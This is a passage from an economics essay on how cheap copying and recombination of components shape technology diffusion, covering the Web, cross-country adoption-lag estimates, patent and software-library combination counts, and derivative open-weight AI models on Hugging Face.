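Copying mattered much more to the supply of services. In *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, Bresnahan (2012) describes the browser as almost purely a recombination of existing elements. Its inventors joined a graphical interface to the Web's protocols for linked documents, and the work was simple enough that one university laboratory could fund it. The browser soon had two million users, according to a venture capitalist who invested in its commercial successor, Netscape.

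By the late 1990s a small company could build most of a Web service from free components. Linux, which Linus Torvalds began as a student in Finland in 1991, ran the computer. Apache received requests from visitors' browsers and sent back pages, and the database MySQL stored the company's information. A short program connected them. When a visitor searched for a book, Apache passed the request to this program, which searched the database for matching titles and put the results into a page. The company had to write only the part specific to its business. Apache began in 1995 as a fork, when a group of website operators combined their own fixes to a server program from the University of Illinois. Within about a year it was the most popular server on the Web.

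Reorganising a business around the Web took longer. According to the US Census Bureau, online sales rose from less than 1 percent of American retail sales at the end of 1999 to about 16 percent in 2024. A shop that sells online needs warehouses, delivery vans and a way to handle returns, and these can't be downloaded as software can. Edquist and Henrekson (2006), in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, found a long delay between the original invention and faster productivity growth for information technology as a whole, as well as for steam and electricity.

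### Why the open network won

The Internet's main competitors in America were subscription services such as CompuServe and AOL, and in France it competed with Minitel, the telephone company's network. Varian argues that these lost because their owners controlled them centrally and left users little room to invent, while the Internet offered a flexible set of components.

In April 1995, Microsoft was about to launch its own subscription service, MSN, when Bill Gates sent an email to the company's executives. He had just watched someone open FedEx's Web page, type in a package number and see where the package was. To offer this on MSN, Gates wrote, FedEx would have had to call Microsoft, negotiate and get the system running there, whereas on the Internet it just set the system up.

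The owner of a closed online service has to decide what belongs on it. Bresnahan points out that AOL or MSN would probably have seen Google, eBay and Amazon as rivals or duplicates of what they already offered, and that Wikipedia and Craigslist would have struggled to pay for space. Each closed service also had its own users and its own email, so a publisher or shop that wanted to reach everyone would have had to make a deal with each service.

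Bresnahan concludes that without the Internet, competition between AOL and MSN would have produced something slower to develop, smaller and less innovative. That is a judgement about what might have happened, and two of Bresnahan's cases show that central control can work. IBM created the standard mainframe computer for business, including most of the parts that customers needed to write their own applications, and Apple later did something similar with the smartphone. Both companies already understood what their customers wanted, whereas openness is more useful when nobody has that understanding.

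### Inventions made for one purpose and used for another

Many reusable components began with a narrow purpose. The army wanted interchangeable parts for guns, and CERN paid for the Web so that physicists could share data. Bresnahan uses a simple model to explain why this happens so often.

Suppose invention $A$ costs $r$ to make and is worth $V(A)$ on its own. If somebody also makes invention $B$, joining the two creates extra value $V(A,B)$, of which the inventor of $A$ gets a share $\lambda$. Let $k$ be the probability, in the inventor's judgement, that $B$ will turn up and fit. The inventor goes ahead if

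$$V(A)-r+\lambda k V(A,B)>0.$$

Suppose inventions $A$ and $B$ each cost 10 to make and are worth 8 alone, and combining them adds 6. Making both costs 20 and yields 22, so society gains. If the inventor of $A$ gets half of the extra value, an inventor who is certain that $B$ will be made expects a profit of 1. One who is less than two-thirds certain expects a loss, and one who has never heard of $B$ expects to lose 2. Stronger patents don't help in that last case, because the inventor won't consider a gain they can't foresee, however large their share.

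The way out is usually a first use that pays for itself. If some group values $A$ at 11, someone will make it for them, and the inventor of $B$ can then see that it exists. Invention can then speed up sharply, because many people in different businesses can try combining $A$ with what they already know. Overly broad patents can do harm at this stage by taking part of the reward from those later inventors, who know more.

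Bresnahan finds this pattern in business computers, personal computers and the Web. Scientists and the military paid for the first electronic computers to do calculations such as artillery tables. IBM, already a leading supplier of office machines, spent its research money on mechanical and electromechanical equipment, and began serious work on business computers only after about 1951. The founders of the personal computer industry sold mainly to hobbyists. In 1978 Apple listed the uses of its Apple II as games, teaching, home accounts and burglar alarms, and the machine's 40-column screen was poor for word processing. Outsiders wrote the spreadsheet and the word processor that put personal computers on office desks.

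The main weakness is that nobody can measure $k$. Bresnahan infers it from what people wrote and did at the time, which is good evidence about a few firms but can't rule out that those firms foresaw office uses and thought them unprofitable. Inventors with narrow funding can also have broad aims. Berners-Lee designed the Web to be entirely general, even though the money came from physics.

The pattern implies that components often exist for years before anyone finds their most valuable use. Easy copying helps that use spread faster once someone finds it, and may shorten the search by letting more people try. It does much less to speed up the component's invention, which has to wait until the component is worth making for some other reason.

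### A digital technology that spread slowly

The three histories show that free components and open access can speed up the creation of applications, and that buildings, equipment and old investments can delay their use. They can't establish a general rate of spread. Economists tell these stories because the technologies became important, so the sample leaves out the failures. The Web also came a century after the electric motor, in a richer and better connected country, so three cases can't separate the effect of being digital from the effect of being recent.

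Home banking by computer shows that digital technology can spread slowly. Corporate treasurers had been able to look up their bank accounts electronically for decades before the Internet reached the public. In 1983 *Time* magazine reported that banks were racing to form joint ventures for home information services. Chemical Bank, Bank of America and Citibank, which had pioneered cash machines, all invested heavily. Publishers tried to sell news and magazines through similar systems, some with AT&T or IBM as partners. A dozen years later none of these efforts had created a mass market.

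The firms had the software and knew that people would eventually bank and read at home, but according to Bresnahan, they didn't know which mix of services would make a household sign up. Banking alone was not worth the trouble, so the banks looked for publishers to join a package. The publishers wanted tight control to stop copying, which made it harder for others to add anything. Many firms experimented in parallel, but each worked inside its own system, so one firm's success would not have become a component for the next.

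An alternative explanation is that too few homes had a computer and a modem. Bresnahan replies that computers and modems spread and improved throughout the period while the services kept failing. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the number of homes with both may have become large enough only around the time the browser appeared.

Minitel's history suggests that equipment did matter. The French telephone company began giving away terminals in the early 1980s, and by the early 1990s more than six million were in use. Customers used them to look up telephone numbers, book train tickets and check their bank accounts, years before most Americans could do any of this at home. Openness can't explain why Minitel spread so quickly, because the company controlled the network, the terminals and the billing. The likelier reasons are that the terminals were free and a single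 system served the whole country. But Minitel could not match the variety of services that people later built on the Web, and its lead did not last.

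## Two centuries of adoption data across countries

Data on many technologies in many countries are a better test of whether free copying speeds up diffusion than a few case histories are. If it does, inventions should have begun to reach other countries much sooner once software became important.

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. This lag was typically about four years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. Judging whether software contributed to the decline requires knowing when the lags began to shrink and how reliable the estimates are.

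### Dating first use from a curve

Few countries recorded when each person first used a telephone or a tractor. Most of the surviving data are quantities, such as the electricity a country produced each year or the number of cars on its roads. The usual S-shaped diffusion curve fits these badly because it describes the share of possible users who have adopted something. That share can't pass 100 percent, but people can keep making more phone calls or taking more flights. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, report that the S-curve failed for 53 percent of 3,921 data series, each covering one technology in one country.

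A simple alternative is to count the years since the United States last used a technology as little as another country does. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States did in 1949, which puts it 41 years behind. Spain was 13 years behind in personal computers in 2002. But these lags don't distinguish a country that started late from one that started early and never used the technology much.

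To separate the two, Comin, Hobijn and Mestieri use both the shape and the height of each country's curve. In simplified form, and after an adjustment for national income, their equation is

$$\ln(\text{use}) = a + bt + c\,\ln(t-\tau-D).$$

Here $t$ is the calendar year, $\tau$ is the year of invention and $D$ is the adoption lag, so $t-\tau-D$ is the number of years since the country started using the technology. For a given technology, $b$ and $c$ are the same in every country, while $a$ and $D$ vary.

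Suppose $c$ is 1 and $b$ is zero, so that use is proportional to the years since a country adopted the technology. An invention of 1900 reaches country A in 1910 and country B in 1940. During the 1950s, the time since adoption rises from 40 years to 50 in A, so use there grows by 25 percent. In B it rises from 10 years to 20, so use doubles. In the 1960s growth slows to 20 percent in A and 50 percent in B. Someone who saw only these growth rates could work out both adoption dates. For example, if use doubles in one decade and rises by half in the next, the country must have adopted the invention ten years before the first of those decades began.

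The intensity of use comes from $a$, the height of the curve. If country B has half as many telephones relative to its income as country A, each measured ten years after the telephone arrived there, B's intensity is half of A's. The published estimates compare each country with the average of 17 rich countries.

The method assumes that $c$ is the same in every country. Sood and Van den Bulte (2016), in *Wider Gaps in a Flatter World?*, object that this rules out differences in how quickly countries take up a technology after it arrives. If telephones spread slowly in a poor country because few people can afford them, the method may date their arrival too early. Comin and Mestieri checked this by letting $c$ vary. In 94 percent of cases, a country's own value did not differ significantly from the common one, and the estimated lags changed little. This is somewhat reassuring, but a real difference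 could easily go undetected in a short or noisy series.

The method also needs data from the early years, when the curve still bends. Without that data, it often gives a start date that is very uncertain or well before the invention, and researchers discard the result. The most recent study, described next, kept only 1,275 of its 2,233 country estimates. For telephones, it kept 49 of 139.

### What the newest estimates show

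In 2026 Carsten Fink, Maria de las Mercedes Menéndez and Julio Raffo, economists at WIPO, applied the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They added electric cars, solar power, wind power and 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks to the older data. The average lag was 41 years, close to the 42 that Comin and Mestieri had found for 25 technologies. Average lags for individual technologies ranged from 119 years for steam and motor ships to 2 years for 4G. Differences between technologies explained about 58 percent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries explained about 28 percent.

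According to the paper's summary, the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure doesn't match the detailed estimates, where the only technologies invented after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with average lags of 7 and 2 years. The 13 technologies invented since 1950 have an average lag of about 17 years, so the 15-year figure probably describes roughly that group, and the fall is large either way.

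Fink and colleagues also report that developing economies use technologies at 53 percent of the intensity of advanced ones, but that average includes the advanced economies themselves, which count as 100 percent. For developing economies alone, the paper's regression gives about 44 percent. The gap also varies widely by technology, with an average of 72 percent for the telegraph and 24 percent for cars.

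### Lags were shrinking before software

Comin and Hobijn wrote that the acceleration "started long before the digital revolution", and they found almost the same rate of change before and after 1950. The low cost of copying software can't have caused the earlier part. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) instead measured how quickly countries catch up with each other in using a technology, and found that speed three times as high for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. But the later group extends into the computer age, so this comparison can't show when the change happened.

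*New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (Van den Bulte, 2000) provides better evidence on timing, from 31 electrical household products in American homes between 1923 and 1996. Van den Bulte measured how long each product took to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual maximum share of households. This took an estimated 13.8 years for a product that reached 5 percent of households in 1946, and 6.9 years for one that reached 5 percent in 1980. Adoption therefore sped up by about 2 percent a year, mostly among products that contained no software, such as refrigerators and washing machines.

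Van den Bulte could explain almost all of the change by rising purchasing power, unemployment, demographic change and the kinds of product on sale. After allowing for these factors, there was no trend left for software or anything else to explain. However, personal computers and video recorders spread unusually fast, and Van den Bulte attributes this to competing technical standards, which gave buyers a choice early on. Two products are too few to show whether the cause was the competing standards or, for the computer, the software it could run.

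Products that needed costly infrastructure, such as radio and television, also spread faster than others once 5 percent of households had them. Van den Bulte measures speed only from that point, by which time broadcasters had already built many of their transmitters. The result therefore need not contradict the history of electric power, where waiting for infrastructure caused much of the delay.

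Schooling and trade are the main rival explanations for the shrinking of adoption lags across countries. An earlier version of the cross-country study, Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2006), covered 21 countries from 1870 to 1998. Where adoption lags mattered, it traced them largely to low educational attainment and little openness to trade. Incomes, schooling and trade have all grown a great deal over two centuries, so lags would probably have shrunk even if components had become no easier to copy and combine.

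Still, a long trend can have different causes at different times. Trade might have shortened adoption lags in the nineteenth century, and software might have shortened them in the late twentieth. A more useful test is whether digital technologies arrived sooner than the earlier trend implies.

### Digital technologies against the old trend

Fink and colleagues fitted a trend to the technologies invented before 1990. For a technology invented in year $y$, it implies a typical lag of

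$$e^{\,4.255-0.00923(y-1820)}$$

years, which shrinks by about 0.9 percent for each later year of invention. The table compares this with the average lags they estimated. The trend was fitted partly to the first six technologies in the table, but 2G, 3G and 4G are a genuine test of it.

| Technology | Invention date used | Lag implied by the trend (years) | Estimated average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
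| Solar power | 1954 | 20 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 17 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 17 | 14 |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 17 | 14 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 16 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 16 | 6 |
| 2G | 1991 | 15 | 8 |
| 3G | 2001 | 13 | 7 |
| 4G | 2009 | 12 | 2 |

All six digital technologies beat the trend and all three energy technologies fell behind it. This is weaker evidence for the claim about digital technology than it appears, because the starting dates are not comparable. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs and electric cars from a General Motors prototype, but they date 2G, 3G and 4G from the launch of commercial service, after engineers had spent years developing them.

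The measured adoption lag for cellphones depends heavily on the starting date. The 1973 date refers to an early demonstration, and an average lag of 14 years puts first use in 1987. Commercial cellular service began in Tokyo in 1979. Counted from 1979, the lag would be 8 years, the same as for 2G and only a year longer than for 3G.

The starting date is an even bigger problem for electric cars. They were already common in American cities around 1900, so a lag counted from the 1890s would exceed a century. Counted from 1973, the estimated lags for 21 countries range from 33 to 40 years and average 37, which puts first use in 2010. That is also the first year in the data on electric cars. The 2010 date may reflect a real start, since Nissan began selling its mass-market Leaf that December, or it may partly reflect when record-keeping began. Electric cars probably did spread slowly, partly because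 government incentives came late, but the 37-year average is little help in measuring how slowly.

A second difficulty is that 3G and 4G upgraded an existing system. By 2009 mobile operators already had masts, licences, shops, billing systems and millions of customers with phones. Adding new radio equipment to old masts is a kind of recombination, and it probably explains much of the speed. But engineers have to install that equipment mast by mast, so the spread of 4G is better evidence for the value of reusing infrastructure than for the value of free copying.

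The Internet is the strongest case in the table, with an adoption lag ten years shorter than the trend implies, although it benefited from existing telephone lines as well as free software. Personal computers could run any software written for them, but their lag was only about three years shorter than the trend implies, because every user still had to buy a machine.

Fink and colleagues also estimate that lags for technologies invented after 1990 fall by 5.7 percent with each later year of invention, about six times the rate for earlier technologies. That group contains only 2G, 3G and 4G, with average lags of 8, 7 and 2 years, so the result depends heavily on 4G. They advise caution about the post-1990 comparison between rich and poor countries because it includes only 12 estimates for advanced economies.

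### Countries that have not adopted yet

Recent technologies appear to spread faster than they do because every dataset has an end date, a problem statisticians call truncation. In data ending in 2025, a technology invented in 2000 can't have a recorded adoption lag above 25 years. A country that first uses it in 2040 will have a lag of 40 years, but that country isn't included in the average.

Suppose five countries always adopt a new technology after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, respectively. Adoption never speeds up, and the true average is always 30 years. A researcher who collects data at the end of 2025 would find the following.

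| Year of invention | Longest possible recorded lag (years) | Lags recorded (years) | Average (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 125 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 |
| 1980 | 45 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 |
| 2000 | 25 | 10, 20 | 15 |
| 2010 | 15 | 10 | 10 |

The recorded average lag falls by two-thirds even though the countries behave the same way each time. A regression of lags on the year of invention would show strong acceleration.

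Fink and colleagues do not describe a correction for this. Comin and Mestieri tested whether their estimates held under different assumptions about the curve's shape, the effect of income and the replacement of old technologies by new ones, but these tests did not address the end date of the data.

Truncation can't explain the whole decline in adoption lags. The average lag is 117 years for spinning machines but 35 for harvesters, which date from 1912, and slow countries had about ninety years to adopt harvesters before the data end. For cellphones, 99 percent of the estimated lags are 19 years or less, well below the maximum of about 30 years possible in the older data. If many countries had still been waiting when the data ended, more of the recorded lags should be near that maximum.

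The risk of underestimating the lag is greater for the newest technologies. The 4G data run to 2023, so no lag can exceed 14 years, and the old trend implied a typical lag of 12. The longest 4G lags are about 4 years, which suggests that the countries in the sample did start early. But the average covers only 32 of the 139 countries. Some of the others have no usable series, and countries that started late have short ones, which are less likely to give precise estimates. For electric cars, with estimates from only 21 countries, the true worldwide lag is probably longer than 37 years. The longest measurable lag would be even shorter for generative AI, which Fink and colleagues leave out because it is so new.

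One remedy is to compare technologies over a fixed period, for example by the share of all countries that adopted each one within ten years. In the invented example, that share is one in five for every technology, and the false acceleration disappears. This works only if researchers count the countries that have not adopted a technology, so they must verify this for each country instead of leaving it out for lack of data.

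### Intensity of use and the cost of devices

Fink and colleagues find signs that the long-widening gap in intensity of use between rich and poor countries has begun to narrow. Average intensity outside the advanced economies was 110 percent of the advanced-economy level for 2G, 98 percent for 3G and 135 percent for 4G. It was much lower for older digital technologies, at 43 percent for cellphones, 44 percent for the Internet and 50 percent for personal computers.

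The figures for 2G, 3G and 4G count people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, while the older figures count devices or users, which is much closer to intensity of use. Coverage can't exceed 100 percent, so countries that start late will close the gap once the leaders approach that limit. WIPO cautions that the narrowing gap may reflect the lower cost and greater adaptability of newer technologies, and that its list of technologies is not exhaustive.

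Sood and Van den Bulte avoided both the invention date and the coverage problem by tracking household ownership. They compiled 848 histories of 15 consumer products in 86 countries between 1977 and 2010, and measured time from when 1 percent of households owned the product. Products spread faster over time, and the acceleration was stronger for reaching 50 percent of households than for reaching 10 percent. But the gap between rich and poor countries widened for the time taken to reach 50 percent, while it stayed about the same for 10 percent.

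They also reviewed earlier research and found mixed evidence for acceleration. Several American studies found acceleration, but others did not. Some studies treated the first year of available data as the year of launch, which makes a product's spread look faster than it was. Even for microwave ovens in the United States, three studies used launch dates up to 11 years apart.

Income is the most likely reason for the widening gap. Electronics and telecommunications products spread faster where incomes grew quickly, but home appliances did not. A family that can't afford a computer gains little from free software. Cheaper phones could remove much of that obstacle, but falling prices would then partly explain any faster spread.

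## Counts of combined parts: patents, software libraries and AI models

The argument's second step is that more experiments lead to more useful combinations. Adoption data only cover a technology after it has been made, so researchers have tested this step by counting combinations. They choose an archive that lists the parts of every new item, and record when each part and each combination of parts first appears.

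### Patents since 1790

The US patent office has the longest such record. Its examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies that make the invention new. Code 505/160, for example, covers measuring and testing with superconductors that work above 30 kelvin. The number before the slash is one of 474 broad classes, and there are about 161,000 codes in all. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) treats the codes on each patent from 1790 to 2010 as the invention's components.

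Suppose the office grants two patents in one year, the first with code A and the second with codes A and B. The next year it grants one with codes A and B, one with codes C, D and E, and one with code E alone. The five patents contain five different codes but only four distinct combinations, because one patent repeats the pair A and B.

The numbers of patents, technology codes and combinations of codes grew at a similar pace until about 1870. New codes then became rare, but about six in ten patents still introduced a new combination, while the rest reused one from an earlier patent. This ratio barely changed in two centuries. Inventions also came to contain more parts. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had a single code, but by 2010 only about 12 percent did.

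The amount of reuse suggests that inventors search selectively. Youn and colleagues estimate that if inventors picked codes at random from a stock of 10,000, they would repeat a combination only about once in 10,000 times. This gives some support to Jones's idea that people find good combinations without examining most of the bad ones.

Youn and colleagues counted whole sets of technology codes, although later papers often describe their result as a steady flow of new pairs. If earlier patents have already joined A with B, B with C, and A with C, the first patent with all three codes has a new set but no new pair. Patents now have more codes on average, which by itself makes an exact repeat of a set less likely. The ratio could therefore stay constant even if patents increasingly reuse familiar pairs.

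The ratio of new combinations to patents doesn't measure how many new combinations appear each year. At six new combinations per ten patents, an office that grants 100,000 patents a year records 60,000 new combinations, and one that grants 200,000 records 120,000. New combinations per year have risen enormously because the number of patents has. More than half of the US patents in the data date from after 1980. Cheap copying may have contributed by making patentable inventions easier to come up with, but so did larger research budgets and changes in patent law, and the counts can't separate these causes. They do show that a patent from the computer age is no more likely to contain a new combination than one from the age of steam.

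Patents from the computer age did not join more distant fields either. Among patents with several codes, the share whose codes all came from one class was about half before 1930 and fell to about 30 percent after the Second World War. It began rising around 1970 and is back to about half. Narrow combinations can still be important. The patent on recombinant DNA, which began the genetic engineering industry, has 24 codes, 20 of them from the same class.

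### Allergy drugs, year by year

Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, asks whether recombination crowds out new ideas. Answering this requires data with a clearer definition of a component, which Teng found in chemistry. The components are functional groups, clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule behaves in the body. An algorithm can list the functional groups in any small-molecule drug, and Teng applied the algorithm to 13,786 anti-allergy drugs that companies patented between 1990 and 2010.

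A drug counts as novel if it contains a group that no earlier drug in the data had. If all its groups appeared in earlier drugs, it counts as a refinement if its maker had combined them before and as a recombination if not. Benadryl's active ingredient contains an amine group and an ether group, and Allegra's contains a carboxyl group. A 1986 drug with all three would be a recombination for the company that made Benadryl's ingredient.

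Recombinations rose from 68 percent of new drugs in 1990 to 82 percent in 2010, while novel drugs fell from 20 percent to 8 percent. Companies kept patenting roughly 650 new drugs a year, even though the stock of known groups grew every year and the number of possible combinations grew much faster. Weitzman's limit on processing ideas would predict this, but research spending on allergies may also have been flat for unrelated reasons.

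The level of recombination depends on the definition. The share averages 79 percent over the period if a combination only has to be new to the company, and 65 percent if it has to be new to the whole market. Value may also have declined even though the total held steady. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new group raised the company's share price more when it patented them, and later patents cited them more often.

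Teng then fitted a growth model to these data. In the model, banning recombination cuts growth by 80 percent at first and eventually to zero, because new groups become ever harder to find. Subsidies for novel drugs raise growth only for a time, while subsidies for recombination raise it permanently. So in this model recombination sustains growth as novelty declines, but at a steady rate. These results come from one kind of drug, and many of the patented molecules never became medicines.

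### Libraries in programmers' questions

Patents omit most open-source software, since its authors give it away. Mészáros and Wachs (2024), in *The Dynamics of Innovation in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, used Stack Overflow, a website where programmers post questions and answers, usually with a piece of code. They extracted the imports, the lines of code that load libraries, from posts in 12 programming languages between 2008 and 2024. They counted a library as new the first time it appeared, and a pair as new the first time both libraries appeared in the same post. To exclude small personal projects, they dropped libraries that programmers rarely imported again.

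Their illustration uses three of Python's standard libraries. The os library handles files and folders, sys gives a program access to Python's own settings, and random produces random numbers.

| Post | Libraries imported | New libraries | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | os, sys | 2 | 1 |
| Second | random, sys | 1 | 1 |
| Third | os, random | 0 | 1 |

Only the combination in the third post is new. A fourth post could not add a new pair from these libraries, because three libraries form only three pairs. Python is far from running out of new pairs. Mészáros and Wachs found 4,366 Python libraries, which form about 9.5 million pairs, though most would be useless.

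In all 12 languages, new libraries became rarer per post as posts accumulated, while new pairs kept appearing at an almost constant rate per post. As with the patents, this shows steady recombination but not acceleration in calendar time. Counting per year would not help, because the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell steeply after ChatGPT appeared, while programmers who took their questions to a chatbot presumably kept combining libraries.

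In these counts, software shows the same pattern as two centuries of patents, most of them for machines and chemicals. This suggests that free copying may not make software recombine in a fundamentally different way. Software could still be faster in absolute terms, since a post may take an hour to write and a patent may take years to obtain.

The study offers better support for the idea that it is useful to have many people experimenting in parallel. Users with at most ten earlier posts in a language were about four times as likely to mention a new library as users with 101 to 1,000, and about three times as likely to use a new pair of libraries. Beginners might combine things that don't belong together, so Mészáros and Wachs repeated the analysis with only the novelties that appeared in at least 1,000 posts and found the same pattern.

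A post is a weak stand-in for an invention because it usually describes a problem, and its code may never have become part of a working program. Software releases are closer to finished products. The extraction was also imperfect, since only 85 percent of the Python imports matched a known library.

### Which combinations are worth packaging

A library is itself a combination that somebody has packaged as a single part. Packaging saves effort, but it also adds one more item for everyone else to search through. *The mathematical structure of innovation*, by Thomas Fink and Ali Teimouri of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, works out when the trade is worth making. (Fink and Teimouri (2019) have no connection with the adoption study by Carsten Fink of WIPO.)

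Combinatorial innovation is like children building toys from a random scoop of Lego. A child who has glued wheels to axles does better than one with only loose bricks, because any toy that needs a wheel also needs an axle. A child who has also glued doors to baseplates does worst, because few toys need that combination and the scoop contains fewer loose bricks.

Fink and Teimouri tested this on English words made of letters, recipes made of ingredients, and medical treatments made of several drugs. They asked whether turning a combination into a single component would let a person make more things from a random handful of components. It did for 3 percent of letter combinations, 0.02 percent of ingredient combinations and 44 percent of drug combinations. At least 96 percent of these modules were complete in themselves, such as a whole word instead of a fragment of one. When Fink and Teimouri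 turned the best pair into a single component and repeated the step 20 times, the number of things a person could make rose between twofold and 28-fold.

Programmers don't choose libraries at random, so the exact numbers don't apply to software. But the result suggests that free packaging will produce many packages that help nobody and a few that help a great deal.

### Shared parts and shared faults

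Imports are highly concentrated. Mészáros and Wachs state in their introduction that the top 10 percent of Python libraries account for about 80 percent of imports, but elsewhere that the top 7 percent account for 90 percent. The two figures can't both be right, because the top 10 percent must account for at least as much as the top 7 percent. The paper's detailed counts support the second figure.

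| Language | Libraries | Share of libraries that makes up 50% of imports | 80% of imports | 90% of imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 4,366 | 0.4% | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| JavaScript | 2,205 | 1.0% | 8.4% | 23.8% |
| Ruby | 385 | 4.7% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| C++ | 801 | 5.9% | 36.0% | 59.9% |

In Python, about 17 libraries account for half of all imports and about 105 account for 80 percent. A volunteer who improves one of them helps many programs, but a mistake spreads just as widely.

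In December 2021 security researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free Java library that programs use to record events. An attacker who got a program to record a certain piece of text, for example by typing it into a login form, could make Log4j fetch code from the attacker's computer and run it. Google engineers found that the flaw affected more than 35,000 Java packages, over 8 percent of the main public collection. Most of these packages used Log4j only through other libraries, sometimes through a chain of several.

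The maintainers of Log4j published a first fix within days, and anyone could copy it for free. Adoption was still slow because people had to find out which programs contained Log4j, then wait for the maintainers of every library between Log4j and those programs to update.

Combining libraries creates its own problems, because programs often use two libraries together when neither depends on the other, and the maintainers of each may never test the pair. If new pairs keep appearing at a steady rate, the number of untested pairs keeps growing, and whoever combines the libraries has to check that they work together.

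### Making one AI model from another

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it in several ways. One is fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, which adjusts the model's parameters slightly. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters so that it learns their format.

Developers can fine-tune a model with less computation by leaving its original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on, called an adapter. Suppose one layer of a model is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, almost 17 million in total. A common kind of adapter consists of two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and the other of 8 by 4,096. Multiplied together, they give a correction for the full table, but they contain only about 65,000 numbers to train and share.

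Merging combines the parameters of two or more models without further training. The simplest form averages them, so a parameter that is 0.8 in one model and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.6 in the merged model. This tends to work only if both models descend from the same base model, so that each parameter has a similar role in both.

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for an ordinary laptop.

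Only merging combines two models, so it is the closest of these methods to recombination in the strict sense. Further training combines a model with data. Compression lets people use a model on equipment that could not otherwise run it, but does not combine the model with anything. It may matter more for diffusion than for invention.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Most open models are on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and can name the parent of each one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used those entries to draw family trees from 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for instance, had 146 documented descendants over several generations. Of the 18 made directly from IBM's model, 13 were compressed copies and five were further-trained versions. Only two of the 18, both further-trained, had descendants of their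 own. Some other families had nearly 40 generations. The ten largest families grew along the same S-shaped curve as the spread of hybrid corn.

A larger count followed within a year. For *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected records of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026 and sorted the derivative models by method.

| How developers made the model | Number of models |
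|---|---|
| Adapter | 270,177 |
| Further training | 243,502 |
| Compression | 124,908 |
| Merging | 14,455 |

Merges are only about 2 percent of documented derivatives. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that they are more common among language models than among image models, and that merged language models are often more popular than their parents. It also found that developers rarely compress image models, even though the image model Flux has more parameters than one widely compressed version of the language model Llama. Whether developers compress a model evidently depends on custom as well as technical need.

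Derivatives rarely become components in their turn. Only 29,286 of the derivatives that Wei and colleagues found, fewer than one in twenty, had any documented derivative of their own, though the newest had had little time to acquire one. For these models the study calculated an index of whether developers had moved on from the parent. It looks at the 90 days after a model's release and counts the later models built on it alone ($X$), on its parent alone ($Z$) and on both ($Y$):

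$$\frac{X-Z}{X+Y+Z}.$$

If three later models build only on the new model, two only on its parent and one on both, the index is $1/6$. It would be 1 if all later models built only on the new model and −1 if they all built only on the parent. The average was −0.53, with the largest cluster close to −1.

Wei and colleagues conclude that most models consolidate existing lines of development instead of starting new ones. This is partly because a few base models are so popular. If a famous parent attracts 950 derivatives in those 90 days and a useful new child attracts 50, the child scores −0.9, even though 50 teams chose it. The index does show that access to thousands of possible starting points has not led developers to spread out among them.

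By February 2026, 69 percent of derivative models came from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). The share from Meta's Llama had fallen from 25 percent in November 2023 to 11 percent. Developers can evidently change their main component within a few years, but they still share one at any given time. The risk resembles that of a popular library but is harder to fix, because a corrected version of Qwen would not repair models already trained further from the old one.

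Laufer and colleagues found another sign that developers follow one another. Two models with the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which suggests that people alter a model in similar directions. Parallel experiments speed up discovery most when they are independent, so a thousand similar derivatives help much less than a thousand different ones. The study compared the models' published descriptions, such as language, task and licence, not their behaviour. Standard templates could explain part of the similarity, since about 30 percent of derivatives had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

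All these counts rely on developers naming the parent model, which Hugging Face does not require or check. More than 60 percent of its models have no documented parent, according to *modelDNA* (2026). Some of these were not built from another model, but others are derivatives whose parent was not recorded. Documented parentage can also be misleading. In 2024 the makers of Reflection-70B presented the model as a breakthrough in further training, but other developers compared its parameters with those of existing models and found that the claims did not hold up.

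Uploads are counted over calendar time, unlike the rates per patent or per post, but they don't show acceleration either. In 2025 developers were adding more than 100,000 models a month. Between February and July 2026 the total rose from about 2.56 million to 2.9 million, or roughly 70,000 a month. Deletions and rounding may account for some of the drop. Most uploads get little use, so neither rate shows how quickly useful models appear.

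Downloads measure use more closely than counts of published models do. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that fine-tuned models received 21 percent of downloads, models with additional pretraining 16 percent, and compressed models 4 percent. Only 7 percent went to models with two or more rounds of derivation. So developers use one another's changes but rarely build long chains of them. Download counts also miss companies connecting unmodified models to their own software and records, a form of recombination that may be more important.

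### Where models are harder to copy than libraries

Outsiders can't merge or compress a closed model, but the wait for an open equivalent is fairly short, even for people with modest equipment. Epoch AI estimated in its *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

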